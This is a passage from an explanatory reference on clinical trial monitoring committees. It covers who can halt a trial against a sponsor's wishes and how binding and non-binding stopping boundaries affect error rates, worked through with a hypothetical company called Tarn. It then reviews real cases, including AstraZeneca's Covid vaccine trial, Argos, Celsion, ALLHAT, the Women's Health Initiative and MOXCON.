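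No monitoring committee is known to have this power, but other parts of trial oversight have similar arrangements. According to CCMO, Dutch law obliges a sponsor to suspend a study if there are sufficient grounds to think that continuing would endanger the participants. The sponsor must tell the ethics committee without undue delay, and the study stays suspended until that committee gives a new positive decision. The sponsor decides whether the grounds are sufficient, so it can keep the study running if it doubts its monitoring committee's findings, but it can't restart a suspended study on its own.

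Siteman Cancer Center's *DSM Instructions* (2023) describe a comparable arrangement for trials at Washington University in St. Louis. When a study is suspended because a monitoring report is missing, it resumes only after the centre's quality and safety committee has received and approved the report. A late report therefore stops the trial, whereas a late decision in Tarn's case would leave the trial running.

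Some protocols get a similar effect from halting rules, which stop enrolment automatically after, for example, a set number of serious reactions. The trial team writes the pause into the protocol in advance, so nobody needs the power to order it. Until March 2024, National Cancer Institute policy required a safety monitoring committee for trials whose halting rules called for an independent evaluation before enrolment could continue. Halting rules work well for harms that the team can foresee, but they don't help with a surprise like Tarn's kidney failures unless a rule happens to cover it.

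### Who can bind a sponsor

Two kinds of body can stop an American drug trial against the sponsor's wishes. The first is the ethics committee, which can suspend or terminate its approval of research that departs from the committee's requirements or has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants (21 CFR 56.113). It must give its reasons and promptly report the action to the investigator, the institution and the FDA.

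Where each hospital has its own ethics committee, each committee's power covers only its own hospital. If one of Tarn's 100 hospitals lost its approval, about 40 of the 4,000 patients would be affected. However, the report to FDA could have wider consequences. The ethics committee at Washington University reports suspensions to both FDA and the federal office that protects people in research, according to Siteman Cancer Center. A central ethics committee covering all the American hospitals could stop the trial at every one of them.

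FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order under 21 CFR 312.42 that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already running. One ground is that participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. During a hold, the sponsor can't give the drug to new patients, and patients already taking it should stop unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. FDA normally tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. The sponsor can resume the trial only after FDA lifts the hold.

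The safety veto exists in clinical trials, but it belongs to bodies that normally don't see unblinded results until the trial ends or crosses a stopping boundary, as Eckstein notes in *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data*. Neither FDA nor an ethics committee would see from its own records that 136 people had died on Tarn's tablet and 104 on placebo. Someone would have to tell them that the recommendation had been refused.

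In the Netherlands, a sponsor that rejects the monitoring committee's advice has to tell the ethics committee. In the United States, a sponsor has no such duty if it doesn't believe its drug caused the harm that prompted the advice. FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial, but that is too late for the participants. Only the committee's members could still speak up, and they have usually promised to keep what they know secret.

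### What a refused committee can do

The members can resign, and the sponsor then has to find new members and explain to them why the old ones left. Resigning doesn't reveal any results, so it doesn't break a promise of confidentiality. But the regulator doesn't necessarily learn of a resignation. Resigning also removes the people who were most worried about the patients, and the sponsor chooses their successors.

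Committee members can write to the ethics committee or the regulator. The EMA accepts that a committee may have to do this if it can't agree with the sponsor, and it is the only option that puts the evidence before someone who can stop the trial. However, the charter can prevent this. Under the DAMOCLES template, members have no right to share confidential information with anyone outside the committee, including the lead investigator. DAMOCLES also suggests a contract that makes the duty of confidentiality clear, particularly in trials with a commercial sponsor. A careful committee would ask for an exception for regulators and ethics committees before signing, when the sponsor has no particular reason to refuse.

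Going public is the riskiest choice. Patients might stop taking a drug that later proved useful, doctors would stop enrolling people, and the members might face legal action. DAMOCLES suggests that charters limit when members may discuss a trial even after it has ended, for example by having them wait until twelve months after the main results are published.

### AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial

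The best-known public dispute between a company and its monitoring committee was about the company's announcement of trial results; the committee had not recommended stopping the trial. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca reported that its Covid-19 vaccine had prevented 79% of symptomatic cases in a trial of 32,449 people, mostly in the United States. The estimate came from 141 cases, and twice as many people received the vaccine as received a placebo.

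Late that day, the trial's monitoring committee contacted AstraZeneca, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID, part of NIH) and BARDA, the US agency that had helped fund the trial. Within hours, NIAID published a statement saying the committee was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information, which might have given an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy. NIAID urged the company to review the data with the committee and publish the most accurate and recent figures as quickly as possible.

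AstraZeneca replied the same day that its figures came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. It said a preliminary look at the fuller analysis was consistent with those figures and promised results within 48 hours. On 25 March it announced an efficacy of 76%, based on 190 cases, with an uncertainty range of 68% to 82%. Both announcements reported 100% efficacy against severe disease, though from very few cases.

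The headline efficacy figure fell by only three points, from 79% to 76%, but the cut-off date mattered more than that drop suggests. The trial had two vaccinated people for every one on placebo, so 79% efficacy with 141 cases implies roughly 42 cases among the vaccinated and 99 on placebo, and 76% with 190 cases implies roughly 62 and 128. The 49 later cases would then split about 20 to 29, an efficacy of around two thirds. This is rough arithmetic from rounded figures, but the newer data appear clearly less favourable than the data AstraZeneca had announced. Newspapers that obtained the committee's letter reported that its members thought the true figure might lie between 69% and 74%. The investigators' journal article in September 2021 put it at 74%.

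The committee wrote privately to three organisations and never had to go public itself, because one of them, NIAID, published a statement without disclosing any interim results. NIAID could do this because it had set up the committee and could speak independently of the company. The pressure worked within two days, although people who saw only the headlines may have doubted the vaccine more than a three-point change justified.

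Tarn chose the committee's members and pays for the trial, and no public institute is involved that could support the committee. The committee could write to FDA, which could impose a hold, but FDA generally can't discuss an unapproved drug's confidential data in public. If FDA disagreed with the committee or was slow to act, any public warning would have to come from the members.

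## What a binding stopping boundary is

A committee's authority is binding if Tarn must carry out what the committee decides. Statisticians also call a stopping boundary binding when the calculation of the trial's error rate assumes that everyone will obey it. A trial can have a binding boundary even if its committee has no power over the sponsor.

Whether a stopping boundary is binding matters when a sponsor refuses advice to stop. Depending on how the statisticians set up the boundary, continuing the trial may leave its statistics valid or make its result unreliable.

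### Why each extra look costs something

The z-score is the gap in deaths divided by its standard error, which in Tarn's trial is roughly the square root of all the deaths so far. With 100 deaths on the tablet and 140 on placebo, the z-score is about 2.6. A positive score here means fewer deaths on the tablet.

The usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists includes a 2.5% risk of an error that favours the drug. Regulators typically hold trials to this 2.5% false positive rate, which a trial with a single test at the end meets by requiring a z-score of at least 1.96.

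Suppose Tarn simplified its plan to one interim look, after 360 of the expected 720 deaths, and one final test. If it used 1.96 both times, the false positive rate would rise to about 4.2%, because a useless tablet would have two chances to look good. The rate doesn't double to 5% because the final test includes the first 360 deaths, so a trial that was lucky at the first look is often still lucky at the end. (The calculations for Tarn in this section are this reference's own arithmetic. The figures in deaths are rough, since a real analysis would also count when each patient died.)

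Group sequential monitoring uses planned interim analyses with stopping boundaries strict enough to keep the false positive rate over the whole trial at 2.5%. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) gives the example of PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial with interim analyses planned after a third, a half and two thirds of the expected events. The trial stopped after the third analysis, when the new drug had crossed the boundary for compelling superiority.

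### Boundaries for benefit

Statisticians can divide the 2.5% between the looks in different ways. Two well-known methods are named after the people who proposed them, O'Brien and Fleming in 1979 and Pocock in 1977. In Tarn's simplified trial they would require roughly these gaps in favour of the tablet:

| Method | Gap needed after 360 deaths | Gap needed after 720 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One test, at the end | No test | 53 |
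| O'Brien-Fleming | 53 | 53 |
| Pocock | 41 | 58 |

Under O'Brien-Fleming, the tablet needs as large a lead halfway through as it would need at the end, which is very hard to achieve with half the deaths, but the final test is almost as easy as if nobody had looked early. Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that finished 55 deaths ahead would fail under it and pass under either of the other plans.

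Both methods require the trial team to fix the number and timing of looks in advance, which is hard to fit around committee members' schedules. In 1983, Lan and DeMets proposed a more flexible method called alpha spending. The team chooses a rule for how much of the 2.5% it may use by each stage of the trial, and calculates the threshold for each look when it happens. But if the tablet is close to the boundary, the committee can't bring its next meeting forward for that reason, because choosing dates based on the results raises the error rate again. FDA suggests deciding in advance what may change the schedule, such as slow enrolment.

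A boundary for benefit is always binding in one direction. FDA's 2019 guidance says that a trial should stop for benefit only if it has met the criteria for doing so. Continuing a trial after its results cross the boundary does not add false positives, because the calculation of the false-positive rate already counts that crossing as a possible error.

### Boundaries for futility

A futility boundary ends a trial that is doing badly. After 360 deaths, Tarn's protocol might set the boundary at a z-score of 0, which would stop the trial if the tablet had no lead, or at 1, which would stop it if the lead were smaller than about 19 deaths.

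Stopping for futility can prevent false positives but can't create them, because nobody concludes that the drug works when a trial stops this way. A useless tablet that was behind at halfway might have reached a positive result by chance if the trial had continued. The actual false positive rate therefore falls a little below 2.5%, and the statisticians have to decide what to do with the difference.

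If a trial's designers treat the futility boundary as non-binding, they leave unused the reduction in false-positive risk that comes from stopping early. The final test still requires a z-score of 1.96, and the trial can continue past the boundary without its false-positive rate exceeding 2.5%. If they treat the boundary as binding, they use that reduction to lower the final threshold. This makes success slightly easier, but keeping the false-positive rate at 2.5% then depends on the trial stopping whenever it crosses the boundary.

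### What ignoring a futility stop costs

How much the error rate rises depends on where the boundary is. This example has no early stop for benefit, only the futility look at half the deaths and the final test.

A is the z-score from the first 360 deaths, and B is the z-score from the second 360 deaths alone. The final z-score, F, is (A + B)/√2. If the tablet does nothing, A and B are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution. This is the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

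Now let D be (A − B)/√2. D follows the same bell curve and is independent of F. Since A equals (F + D)/√2, A is above 0 exactly when D is above −F. For a trial whose final score is f, the chance of this is Φ(f), where Φ(f) is the share of the bell curve that lies below f. If φ is the height of the curve and c is the final threshold, the chance that a useless tablet passes both the interim look and the final test is:

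∫ from c to ∞ of φ(f) Φ(f) df = ½ × (1 − Φ(c)²)

Setting this equal to 0.025 gives Φ(c)² = 0.95, so Φ(c) = √0.95 ≈ 0.9747 and c ≈ 1.954. If Tarn then ignored every futility stop, only the final threshold would apply, and the false positive rate would be 1 − √0.95, or about 2.53%.

For a stop below z = 1, the same steps apply, except that A is above 1 when D is above √2 − F. The equation becomes:

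∫ from c to ∞ of φ(f) Φ(f − √2) df = 0.025

This threshold has to be solved numerically. It is about 1.85, and an ineffective tablet exceeds it in about 3.2% of trials.

| Futility stop assumed in the calculation | Final threshold (z-score) | Gap in deaths needed at the end | False positive rate if Tarn ignores every stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 53 | 2.5% |
| Below z = 0 | 1.954 | 52 | 2.53% |
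| Below z = 1 | 1.85 | 50 | 3.2% |

Ignoring the first kind of stop barely raises the false positive rate, because a useless drug that is behind at halfway hardly ever recovers enough to pass. In a trial with a single test at 1.96, only about one in 80 false positives was behind at halfway. About one in five had a z-score below 1 at that point. If a calculation assumes those trials will stop and they continue, the false positive rate will exceed the calculated rate by much more.

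A sponsor that sometimes obeyed the boundary and sometimes didn't would have an error rate between 2.5% and the figure in the last column. Nobody could calculate the exact rate without knowing how the sponsor decided when to obey.

### Why regulators prefer non-binding futility boundaries

Making a futility boundary binding only slightly raises a trial's chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the tablet works as well as Tarn hopes, and a trial with one final test would have a 90% chance of showing it. If the trial always stopped below z = 1 and the final threshold stayed at 1.96, that chance would fall to about 85%. Lowering the threshold to 1.85, as a binding boundary would allow, would raise it to only about 86%. If the trial stopped below z = 0 instead, the chance would be close to 90% whether or not the threshold was lowered.

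The futility stop reduces the trial's power by more than a binding calculation can restore. Even if the tablet worked as hoped, the trial would fall below z = 1 at the interim look about one time in ten. *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* notes that futility stops end trials because of interim results that may be imprecise. A committee might therefore have good reason to continue a trial just below the boundary, especially if other outcomes looked encouraging.

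The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings regulators and the drug industry together to write common standards, generally recommends non-binding futility rules in its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). Its reason is that deciding whether to stop "is usually not an algorithmic process" and may depend on safety or other measures of benefit. If a committee considered these and continued a trial that had met a binding rule for stopping, it would compromise the trial's result.

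FDA is willing to accept binding rules, but it enforces them. If a trial continues after meeting a binding futility rule, FDA will likely treat it as having failed to show a benefit, "regardless of the outcome at the final analysis". Suppose Tarn's calculation assumed the trial would stop if the interim z-score fell below 1, and the company continued after a score of 0.5. Even if the trial finished with 320 deaths on the tablet and 400 on placebo, as Tarn had hoped, FDA would probably not accept it as evidence that the tablet works. A sponsor that rejects its committee's advice faces no comparable penalty for that alone.

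Some trials use binding rules. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline on reporting adaptive trials, reproduces the plan of a cancer trial with 197 patients in each group. The trial was to continue past its interim look only if the p-value was between 0.0233 and 0.5. A p-value is the chance that a useless treatment would produce a result at least as good as the one observed, so the upper limit of 0.5 corresponds to a z-score of 0. Under the guideline, researchers should report whether their rules were binding, so that readers can interpret any decision to overrule them.

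Trial designers can also plan cautiously for a committee that may either follow or ignore futility boundaries. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* leaves the thresholds for benefit unadjusted, as if the committee might ignore every futility stop, but estimates the trial's chance of success as if the committee would obey every one. The paper describes this approach as following regulators' guidance. The approach protects the false positive rate if the trial continues past a futility boundary, and it keeps the sponsor from overestimating the chance of success if the trial stops there.

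### Who can depart from a boundary

A committee does not have to recommend stopping when a trial crosses a boundary, and the sponsor does not have to accept the committee's advice. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA says it expects the sponsor to instruct the committee to use its own judgement when other findings complicate a boundary crossing.

*Study protocol for ACTIVE study* (Haldrup, Mohamad and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in 58 patients that compares two ways of draining fluid from the brain after a bleed. The team will consider stopping early if a comparison of harms gives a p-value below 20%, but the protocol labels this threshold "non-binding", so the committee need not follow it. The sponsor need not follow the committee either, because the committee acts "in an advisory capacity to the sponsor". A non-binding threshold is sensible here, because a harmless device would often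 trigger such a loose threshold by chance.

If Tarn's futility boundary is non-binding, continuing past it does not raise the false positive rate above the planned level, whether the committee decides to continue or Tarn overrules a recommendation to stop. If the boundary is binding, continuing raises the rate by the same amount in either case, because the calculation depends only on whether the trial stopped. A sponsor that rejects advice to stop for futility, as the company Argos did in a cancer trial discussed later, may therefore be able to finish with a valid result if its committee worked with a non-binding boundary.

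Even if the final result is valid, patients may have spent another year on a tablet that doesn't work, exposed to its side effects. The statistics can show only whether the trial's conclusion is reliable.

### Stopping for benefit before the boundary

Departing from a boundary for benefit is much more serious. Suppose Tarn uses the O'Brien-Fleming method, which requires about 53 fewer deaths on the tablet than on placebo to stop at the interim look. The committee sees 159 deaths on the tablet and 201 on placebo, a difference of 42, with a z-score of about 2.2. That would be enough to claim success in a trial with a single test, and some committee members might feel they can't keep giving patients the placebo.

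If the committee recommends stopping and Tarn agrees, the company has claimed a benefit at a point where the calculation didn't allow for one. A committee that would stop at any z-score above 2.2, and otherwise wait for the planned final test, would raise the false positive rate from 2.5% to about 3.2%. But nobody knows whether the committee was following that rule. It might also have stopped at 2.0, or asked for another look a month later. FDA concludes that a trial can't preserve its false positive rate in this situation and that the results may be hard to interpret. A trial of the cancer drug sunitinib, discussed later, ran into this problem.

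This is also why FDA says that a trial may need protection against false positives even if its team plans to stop early only for futility. Once the committee has seen the outcomes by treatment group, it might find them persuasive enough to recommend stopping for benefit instead.

Early stopping also distorts the estimated size of the benefit, even when the trial has properly crossed its boundary. With 360 deaths, the smallest lead that crosses the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is about 153 deaths against 207, or 26% fewer on the tablet. Tarn designed its trial to find a 20% reduction. If that is the true effect, the trial can stop at the interim look only when chance has exaggerated it. ICH advises sponsors to plan in advance to correct for this. More patients will have died or recovered between the data cut-off and the decision to stop, and ICH wants sponsors to report the result with and without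 those later data.

Stopping for harm does not raise the false positive rate, whether or not the results have crossed a boundary, because the sponsor makes no claim that the drug works. The committee may still be wrong and cause a useful drug to be lost. But while protecting the error rate is a strong reason to limit early stopping for benefit, it gives Tarn no reason to continue a trial that its committee believes is killing people.

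## Cases in which advice was refused, delayed or bypassed

Two companies, Argos and Celsion, continued their trials after a committee reported that the treatment was unlikely to work. In several publicly funded trials, the people in charge stopped a treatment when the committee had not advised them to, or when its members could not agree. In other trials the sponsor eventually stopped for harm, but patients kept taking the drug for days or weeks while people met to discuss what to do.

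### Argos's kidney cancer vaccine

Argos Therapeutics, a small American company, made a vaccine called rocapuldencel-T from each patient's own tumour and immune cells. It was meant to train the immune system to attack kidney cancer that had spread. The company's unblinded ADAPT trial, which is separate from the Alzheimer's trial of the same name described below, enrolled 462 patients at 107 hospitals between January 2013 and July 2015. Two thirds received the vaccine with sunitinib, a standard drug, and one third received standard treatment alone.

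Argos Therapeutics planned its final survival analysis for after 290 deaths. The monitoring committee met in February 2017, after about 217 patients had died. Median survival was 27.7 months with the vaccine and 32.4 months without it. The hazard ratio, the death rate with the vaccine divided by the rate without it, was 1.10. This was above the futility boundary of 0.98, and the committee recommended ending the trial. Argos announced the recommendation on 22 February in *Committee Recommends Discontinuation of Argos’ Phase III Renal Cell Carcinoma Study* (2017). Its shares fell 66% that day, according to BioCentury's *Argos plummets on futility analysis of rocapuldencel-T for RCC* (2017).

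Argos kept the trial open while it analysed the data and talked to the FDA. It gave its reasons two months later in *Argos Reports Interim Results Of The ADAPT Trial*. Half the patients had been in the trial for less than 20 months, and more than half were still alive. The company believed a vaccine that builds immune memory might take a long time to affect survival. The committee had also found the vaccine generally well tolerated. Before deciding, the company had discussed the results with the trial's two lead investigators. One of them, Robert Figlin, told investors that he wanted longer follow-up before judging the vaccine.

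The trial had also not gone as Argos expected. BioWorld reports that the company had assumed a median survival of 16 months on standard treatment, about half the actual figure. Of the 307 people assigned to the vaccine, 39 never received a dose.

These were fair reasons to doubt that the trial had tested the vaccine well, but they were weak reasons to expect it to succeed. To show a statistically significant benefit at 290 deaths, Argos needed an overall hazard ratio of about 0.78 or lower. Given a ratio of 1.10 over the first 217 deaths, the ratio over the last 73 would have had to be roughly 0.3. In other words, vaccinated patients would have had to start dying at less than a third of the rate of the others. Argos had designed the trial around a ratio of 0.708. If the vaccine had begun to work that well on the day the committee met, the chance of a positive result would still have been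 below one in a thousand. (This is approximate, because it ignores the small adjustment for the interim looks.)

Argos also presented two new analyses. In the first third of patients to enrol, who had the longest follow-up, the hazard ratio was 0.88, favouring the vaccine. But the company chose that group after seeing the overall result, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.56 to 1.36. In the second analysis, Argos reported that patients whose immune cells responded to the vaccine were living longer than the whole vaccine group. A patient counted as a responder if the cells rose on at least one test, so those who lived longer had more chances to qualify. Fitter patients may also respond better to any vaccine.

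On the investor call, the analyst Mike King asked how many trials had shown a benefit after a committee recommended stopping them with 75% of the deaths counted, and said he knew of none. Argos's chief executive, Jeff Abbey, replied that showing a late benefit in some patients was a different question from meeting the trial's original goal. He also conceded that the FDA was unlikely to approve the vaccine on this trial alone.

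The Hospitalist reports that the company submitted an amended protocol to the FDA but later discontinued the trial. The committee had been right about the question it was asked. The harm to patients was probably modest, because enrolment had closed in 2015 and only about 67 people were still receiving the vaccine at the time of the interim analysis, though they kept having injections that were very unlikely to help them. Once Argos had published the survival figures for each group, nobody could run the rest of the trial without knowing which group was ahead.

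### Celsion's liver cancer trial

Celsion's dispute was much closer. Its OPTIMA trial of 556 patients tested ThermoDox, a heat-activated form of a chemotherapy drug, alongside a procedure that destroys liver tumours with heat. At the second interim analysis, on 9 July 2020, the hazard ratio was 0.903, just above the futility boundary of 0.900. According to OncLive's *Phase 3 OPTIMA Trial in HCC to Continue to Follow Patients* (2020), the committee recommended that Celsion consider stopping but left the choice to the company because the result was so uncertain.

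Celsion could continue without refusing any advice. In August it said in *Ongoing Analysis of Unblinded Study Data* (2020) that it would keep following the patients' survival, and suggested that the data might not yet be mature. Its chief executive said publicly that the company had never expected the recommendation and that the science did not support it.

Celsion then asked an outside research contractor and NIH to analyse the data, and neither found a reason to continue. In February 2021 it told investors in a letter that it would have the hospitals stop following patients, and it closed the database at 185 deaths. Awesome Capital's *Celsion CEO on broad DNA vaccine* (2021) reproduces the letter.

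The committee's doubts proved justified, but Celsion's response was reasonable. A gap of 0.003 between the result and the boundary is almost no evidence about whether a drug works. The company was continuing to record deaths, which exposes patients to far less risk than continuing to treat them. It also submitted its view to analysts with no stake in the drug and accepted their answer within about seven months.

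### A split vote over a blood pressure drug

ALLHAT was a large American trial of blood pressure drugs in people aged 55 and over at high risk of heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, ran it. It compared chlorthalidone, an old and cheap diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed salt and water), with three newer drugs, including doxazosin. Barry Davis and Jeffrey Cutler recount what happened to the doxazosin group in a chapter of DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's casebook *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2006).

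In mid-1999 the monitoring board noticed that doxazosin was no better than chlorthalidone at preventing the trial's main outcome, heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease. More of the patients taking doxazosin were also developing heart failure. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has heart failure, so the board asked for a check of the diagnoses. Reviewers examined 50 cases and agreed with the diagnosis in 90% of them, at the same rate for both drugs.

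By the board's meeting on 6 January 2000, the figures were these:

| Outcome | Chlorthalidone (15,255 patients) | Doxazosin (9,061 patients) | Relative risk on doxazosin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or coronary death (main outcome) | 608 | 365 | 1.03 |
| Death from any cause | 851 | 514 | 1.03 |
| Stroke | 351 | 244 | 1.19 |
| Heart failure | 420 | 491 | 2.04 |

Of the patients on doxazosin, 491 developed heart failure, compared with about 250 expected at the rate seen with chlorthalidone. The trial had a 2% chance of showing a benefit from doxazosin on the main outcome by its scheduled end, even if the drug was as good as the planners had hoped.

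The board agreed unanimously to continue testing the other two newer drugs but was closely divided on doxazosin. Davis and Cutler don't give the count. The members who wanted to continue with doxazosin still had doubts about the heart failure diagnoses and thought that late reports might change the main result. They also worried about a bias in favour of chlorthalidone. That was a sensible concern, because chlorthalidone is a diuretic and removes the excess fluid that helps doctors recognise heart failure.

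With the agreement of the board's chair, the institute asked three outside experts for a second opinion. When they met on 21 January, they would have accepted continuing because death rates were similar, but concluded that it wasn't justified given how little chance doxazosin had of proving better and how serious heart failure was. The institute's director accepted their recommendation on 24 January. In *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, DeMets and his co-editors say split votes are very common and leave the sponsor in a difficult position. In three of their nine trials that showed harm, a second committee was formally consulted before the final decision.

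The board had given the director no clear advice, so he had not overruled it. The decision looks sound in hindsight. Doctors had been prescribing more drugs of doxazosin's type, but they began prescribing fewer after the results came out.

### The oestrogen-alone trial

The Women's Health Initiative, another NIH programme, ran two trials of hormone treatment in women aged 50 to 79. One tested oestrogen with progestin in 16,608 women, and the other tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The first trial ended in 2002 after its monitoring board recommended stopping because of breast cancer. NIH itself ended the second because the pills had increased strokes and had not protected the heart, according to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*.

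The Women's Health Initiative's monitoring board reviewed the oestrogen-alone results in November and December 2003, according to NIH. Some members wanted to stop, and others wanted to continue after sending participants a letter about the findings, *More from the Women's Health Initiative* reports. NIH decided on 2 February 2004 to stop the pills, about a year early. Officials made the decision "at the top level" of the agency, according to a news report reposted by NATAP, an AIDS treatment advocacy group.

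The members who wanted to continue had a reasonable argument, since the women had stayed in the trial after receiving letters about the stroke risk in 2000 and 2002, and only a year remained. But NIH did not consider an increased risk of stroke acceptable in a study of healthy women. The final results support NIH's reading of the data. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* gives a hazard ratio for stroke of 1.35, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.70. Another year of treatment would probably have made that estimate only a little more precise.

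The research continued after the women stopped taking the pills. NIH asked them to enter a follow-up phase, and more than three quarters of the survivors later agreed to a longer extension, so the researchers could still study how the years of treatment had affected the women.

### WISDOM and the Medical Research Council

In October 2002, Britain's Medical Research Council closed WISDOM, a trial it was funding of long-term hormone treatment after menopause, although the investigators, the steering committee and the monitoring committee all supported continuing. The American trial of oestrogen with progestin had stopped earlier that year, and the council reviewed the new evidence before closing WISDOM, as *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* describes.

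British steering committees normally include independent members, but even with the steering committee's support, the monitoring committee could not keep the trial open against the funder's wishes.

It is harder to say who was right here than in the American trials. The council had strong evidence from a larger trial that the risks of combined treatment were likely to outweigh the benefits. The committees had the same evidence and also knew how the women in WISDOM were doing. Closing the trial may have done more damage than the council expected. The council paid for final visits and some statistical help, but key staff found other jobs before anyone had coded and analysed the data, and the main results came out years late.

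### The Alzheimer's prevention trial

The Alzheimer's Disease Anti-inflammatory Prevention Trial tested whether two common painkillers, celecoxib and naproxen, could prevent dementia. The National Institute on Aging, part of NIH, sponsored the trial, which gave one of the drugs or a placebo to 2,528 people aged 70 or over who had a close relative with dementia. The monitoring committee had four voting members from outside the trial and three non-voting members from within it, including the director of the coordinating centre. The committee advised both the steering committee and the institute.

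In September 2004, the drug company Merck withdrew rofecoxib, a drug similar to celecoxib, after the monitoring board of a rofecoxib trial recommended ending that trial because of heart problems. On Friday 17 December, results from a trial of celecoxib for preventing bowel polyps showed that the drug had more than doubled the risk of serious heart events. The Alzheimer's trial used the same dose as one group in that trial. The same day, its steering committee consulted the institute and the chair of the monitoring committee and voted to suspend both celecoxib and naproxen. On 20 December, NIH announced at a press conference an apparent increase in heart attacks and strokes among people taking naproxen. The FDA put the trial on clinical hold three days later.

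The investigators published the figures two years later in *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* (2006):

| Group | People with an event | People followed | Hazard ratio against placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 28 | 717 | 1.10 (0.67 to 1.79) |
| Naproxen | 40 | 713 | 1.63 (1.04 to 2.55) |
| Placebo | 37 | 1,070 | |

An event here means a heart attack, stroke, heart failure, transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode), or death from heart disease or stroke. Celecoxib, the drug that had caused the alarm, looked fairly safe in this trial, and naproxen looked worse.

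In *ADAPT* (2006), the cardiologist Steven Nissen harshly criticised the way the Alzheimer's trial was stopped. He accepted that both Merck and the celecoxib polyp trial had followed proper procedure, because an independent board had reviewed the results and recommended stopping. In the Alzheimer's trial, he wrote, NIH officials had looked at the data on their own initiative, seen a marginal difference and stopped the trial. He had earlier called the public warning "the medical equivalent of yelling 'fire' in a crowded auditorium". On the usual measure of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, the hazard ratio for naproxen was 1.57, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.81, which is compatible with no effect. Ordinary stopping boundaries would not have allowed the trial to end on such evidence.

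The investigators replied in *The Suspension of Treatments in ADAPT* (Breitner, Martin and Meinert, 2006) that the steering committee, not NIH, had decided to suspend the treatments. They agreed that the naproxen data alone would not have justified suspending naproxen, and gave largely practical reasons for doing so. To continue, they would have needed new consent forms and approval from seven ethics committees, and giving people naproxen after withdrawing celecoxib would have implied that naproxen was safe. They also argued that stopping for harm does not need the same proof as stopping for benefit, especially in a prevention trial with healthy people who could expect no short-term gain. They wrote that none of the trial's leaders would have advised their own mother to stay on the treatments.

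The dates support the investigators' account of who made the decision. By their own dating, the NIH director's office reviewed the heart data on 20 December, three days after the steering committee's vote. Nissen's view of the announcement is better supported. The steering committee had suspended naproxen mainly because of the difficulties of continuing, but NIH presented the suspension to the public as a warning about the drug. The investigators themselves called the publicity "lamentable and somewhat misleading".

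Nobody describes a meeting of the full monitoring committee between the Friday news and the vote. A meeting would have made little difference to the treatments, because the FDA's hold stopped them all six days after the vote, and lifting it would have taken months. But the committee could have given NIH a considered judgement on the naproxen figures before NIH spoke to the press. Nissen cited an analysis of 23 studies in which people taking naproxen had about the same heart risk as others. The investigators pointed to newer studies that found a moderate increase. All of those were observational studies, which compare people who chose to take a drug with people who didn't.

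The steering committee's main argument, that stopping for harm needs less evidence, is sound, but it is a poor reason for leaving out the monitoring committee, whose job was to weigh that evidence. A committee can hold a conference call within a day or two.

### Three weeks in a heart failure trial

MOXCON tested moxonidine, a drug that dampens the nervous system's stress signals, in people with heart failure. Eli Lilly and Solvay sponsored the trial at 425 centres in 17 countries. They planned to enrol about 4,500 patients and follow them until 724 had died. The first patient joined in May 1998. Members of the trial's monitoring board give the number of deaths at each step in their account of the trial, which appears in the casebook edited by DeMets and colleagues.

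On 2 February 1999 the board learned on a conference call that 25 patients had died on moxonidine and 14 on placebo. The members thought the numbers were too small to judge, but they decided not to wait for their next meeting, planned for 9 March. When they spoke again on 16 February, the count was 37 to 20, and they recommended stopping the trial immediately.

A gap of 17 among 57 deaths is a little over two standard errors. A committee following RESTART's guide of three standard errors would have stayed silent at this point. MOXCON's board used a much looser rule for harm and reasoned that a drug with this record was very unlikely to save lives.

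The board's chair sent the data to the trial's executive committee and proposed a joint meeting with the sponsors. They met on 9 March at a cardiology conference that many of them were due to attend. By then the death count was 46 to 25. Some members of the executive committee wanted to continue for a few more weeks. They argued that fewer than a tenth of the expected deaths had occurred, that an early excess might reverse over two years of treatment, and that no one was likely to test the idea again if this trial ended. Those present agreed, as a compromise, to suspend enrolment, lower the dose for patients on the highest one, and rewrite the protocol. Two days later the sponsors' senior managers stopped the trial altogether.

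The decision came 23 days after the recommendation. When the researchers closed the count on 12 March, 54 patients had died on moxonidine and 32 on placebo, 17 and 12 more than the board had seen on 16 February. The delay did not cause all of the additional deaths, because some had probably happened before 16 February and been reported late, some patients would have died on any treatment, and stopping moxonidine suddenly carried its own risk of a rebound effect. But the number of patients in the trial also rose from 1,639 to 1,933, so doctors assigned nearly 300 more people to moxonidine or placebo after the board had advised stopping.

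The board's members later wrote that both committees had thought the short continuation appropriate. That judgement seems too generous, because the board had asked for an immediate stop and the date of a conference largely determined when anyone acted on its request. The sponsors could have paused enrolment on 17 February while they waited for the meeting.

However, the argument that an early excess of deaths might reverse had some support from HERS, an earlier trial of hormone treatment in women with heart disease. Early in that trial, the hormone group had more coronary deaths (p = 0.02). The board chose to continue, partly because most doctors believed the treatment protected the heart and the board wanted a definitive answer. The trend reversed, and the final hazard ratio on the main outcome was 0.99. In MOXCON, the excess of deaths on moxonidine grew steadily until the trial ended, but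 nobody can know what two more years would have shown.

### How long it took to act

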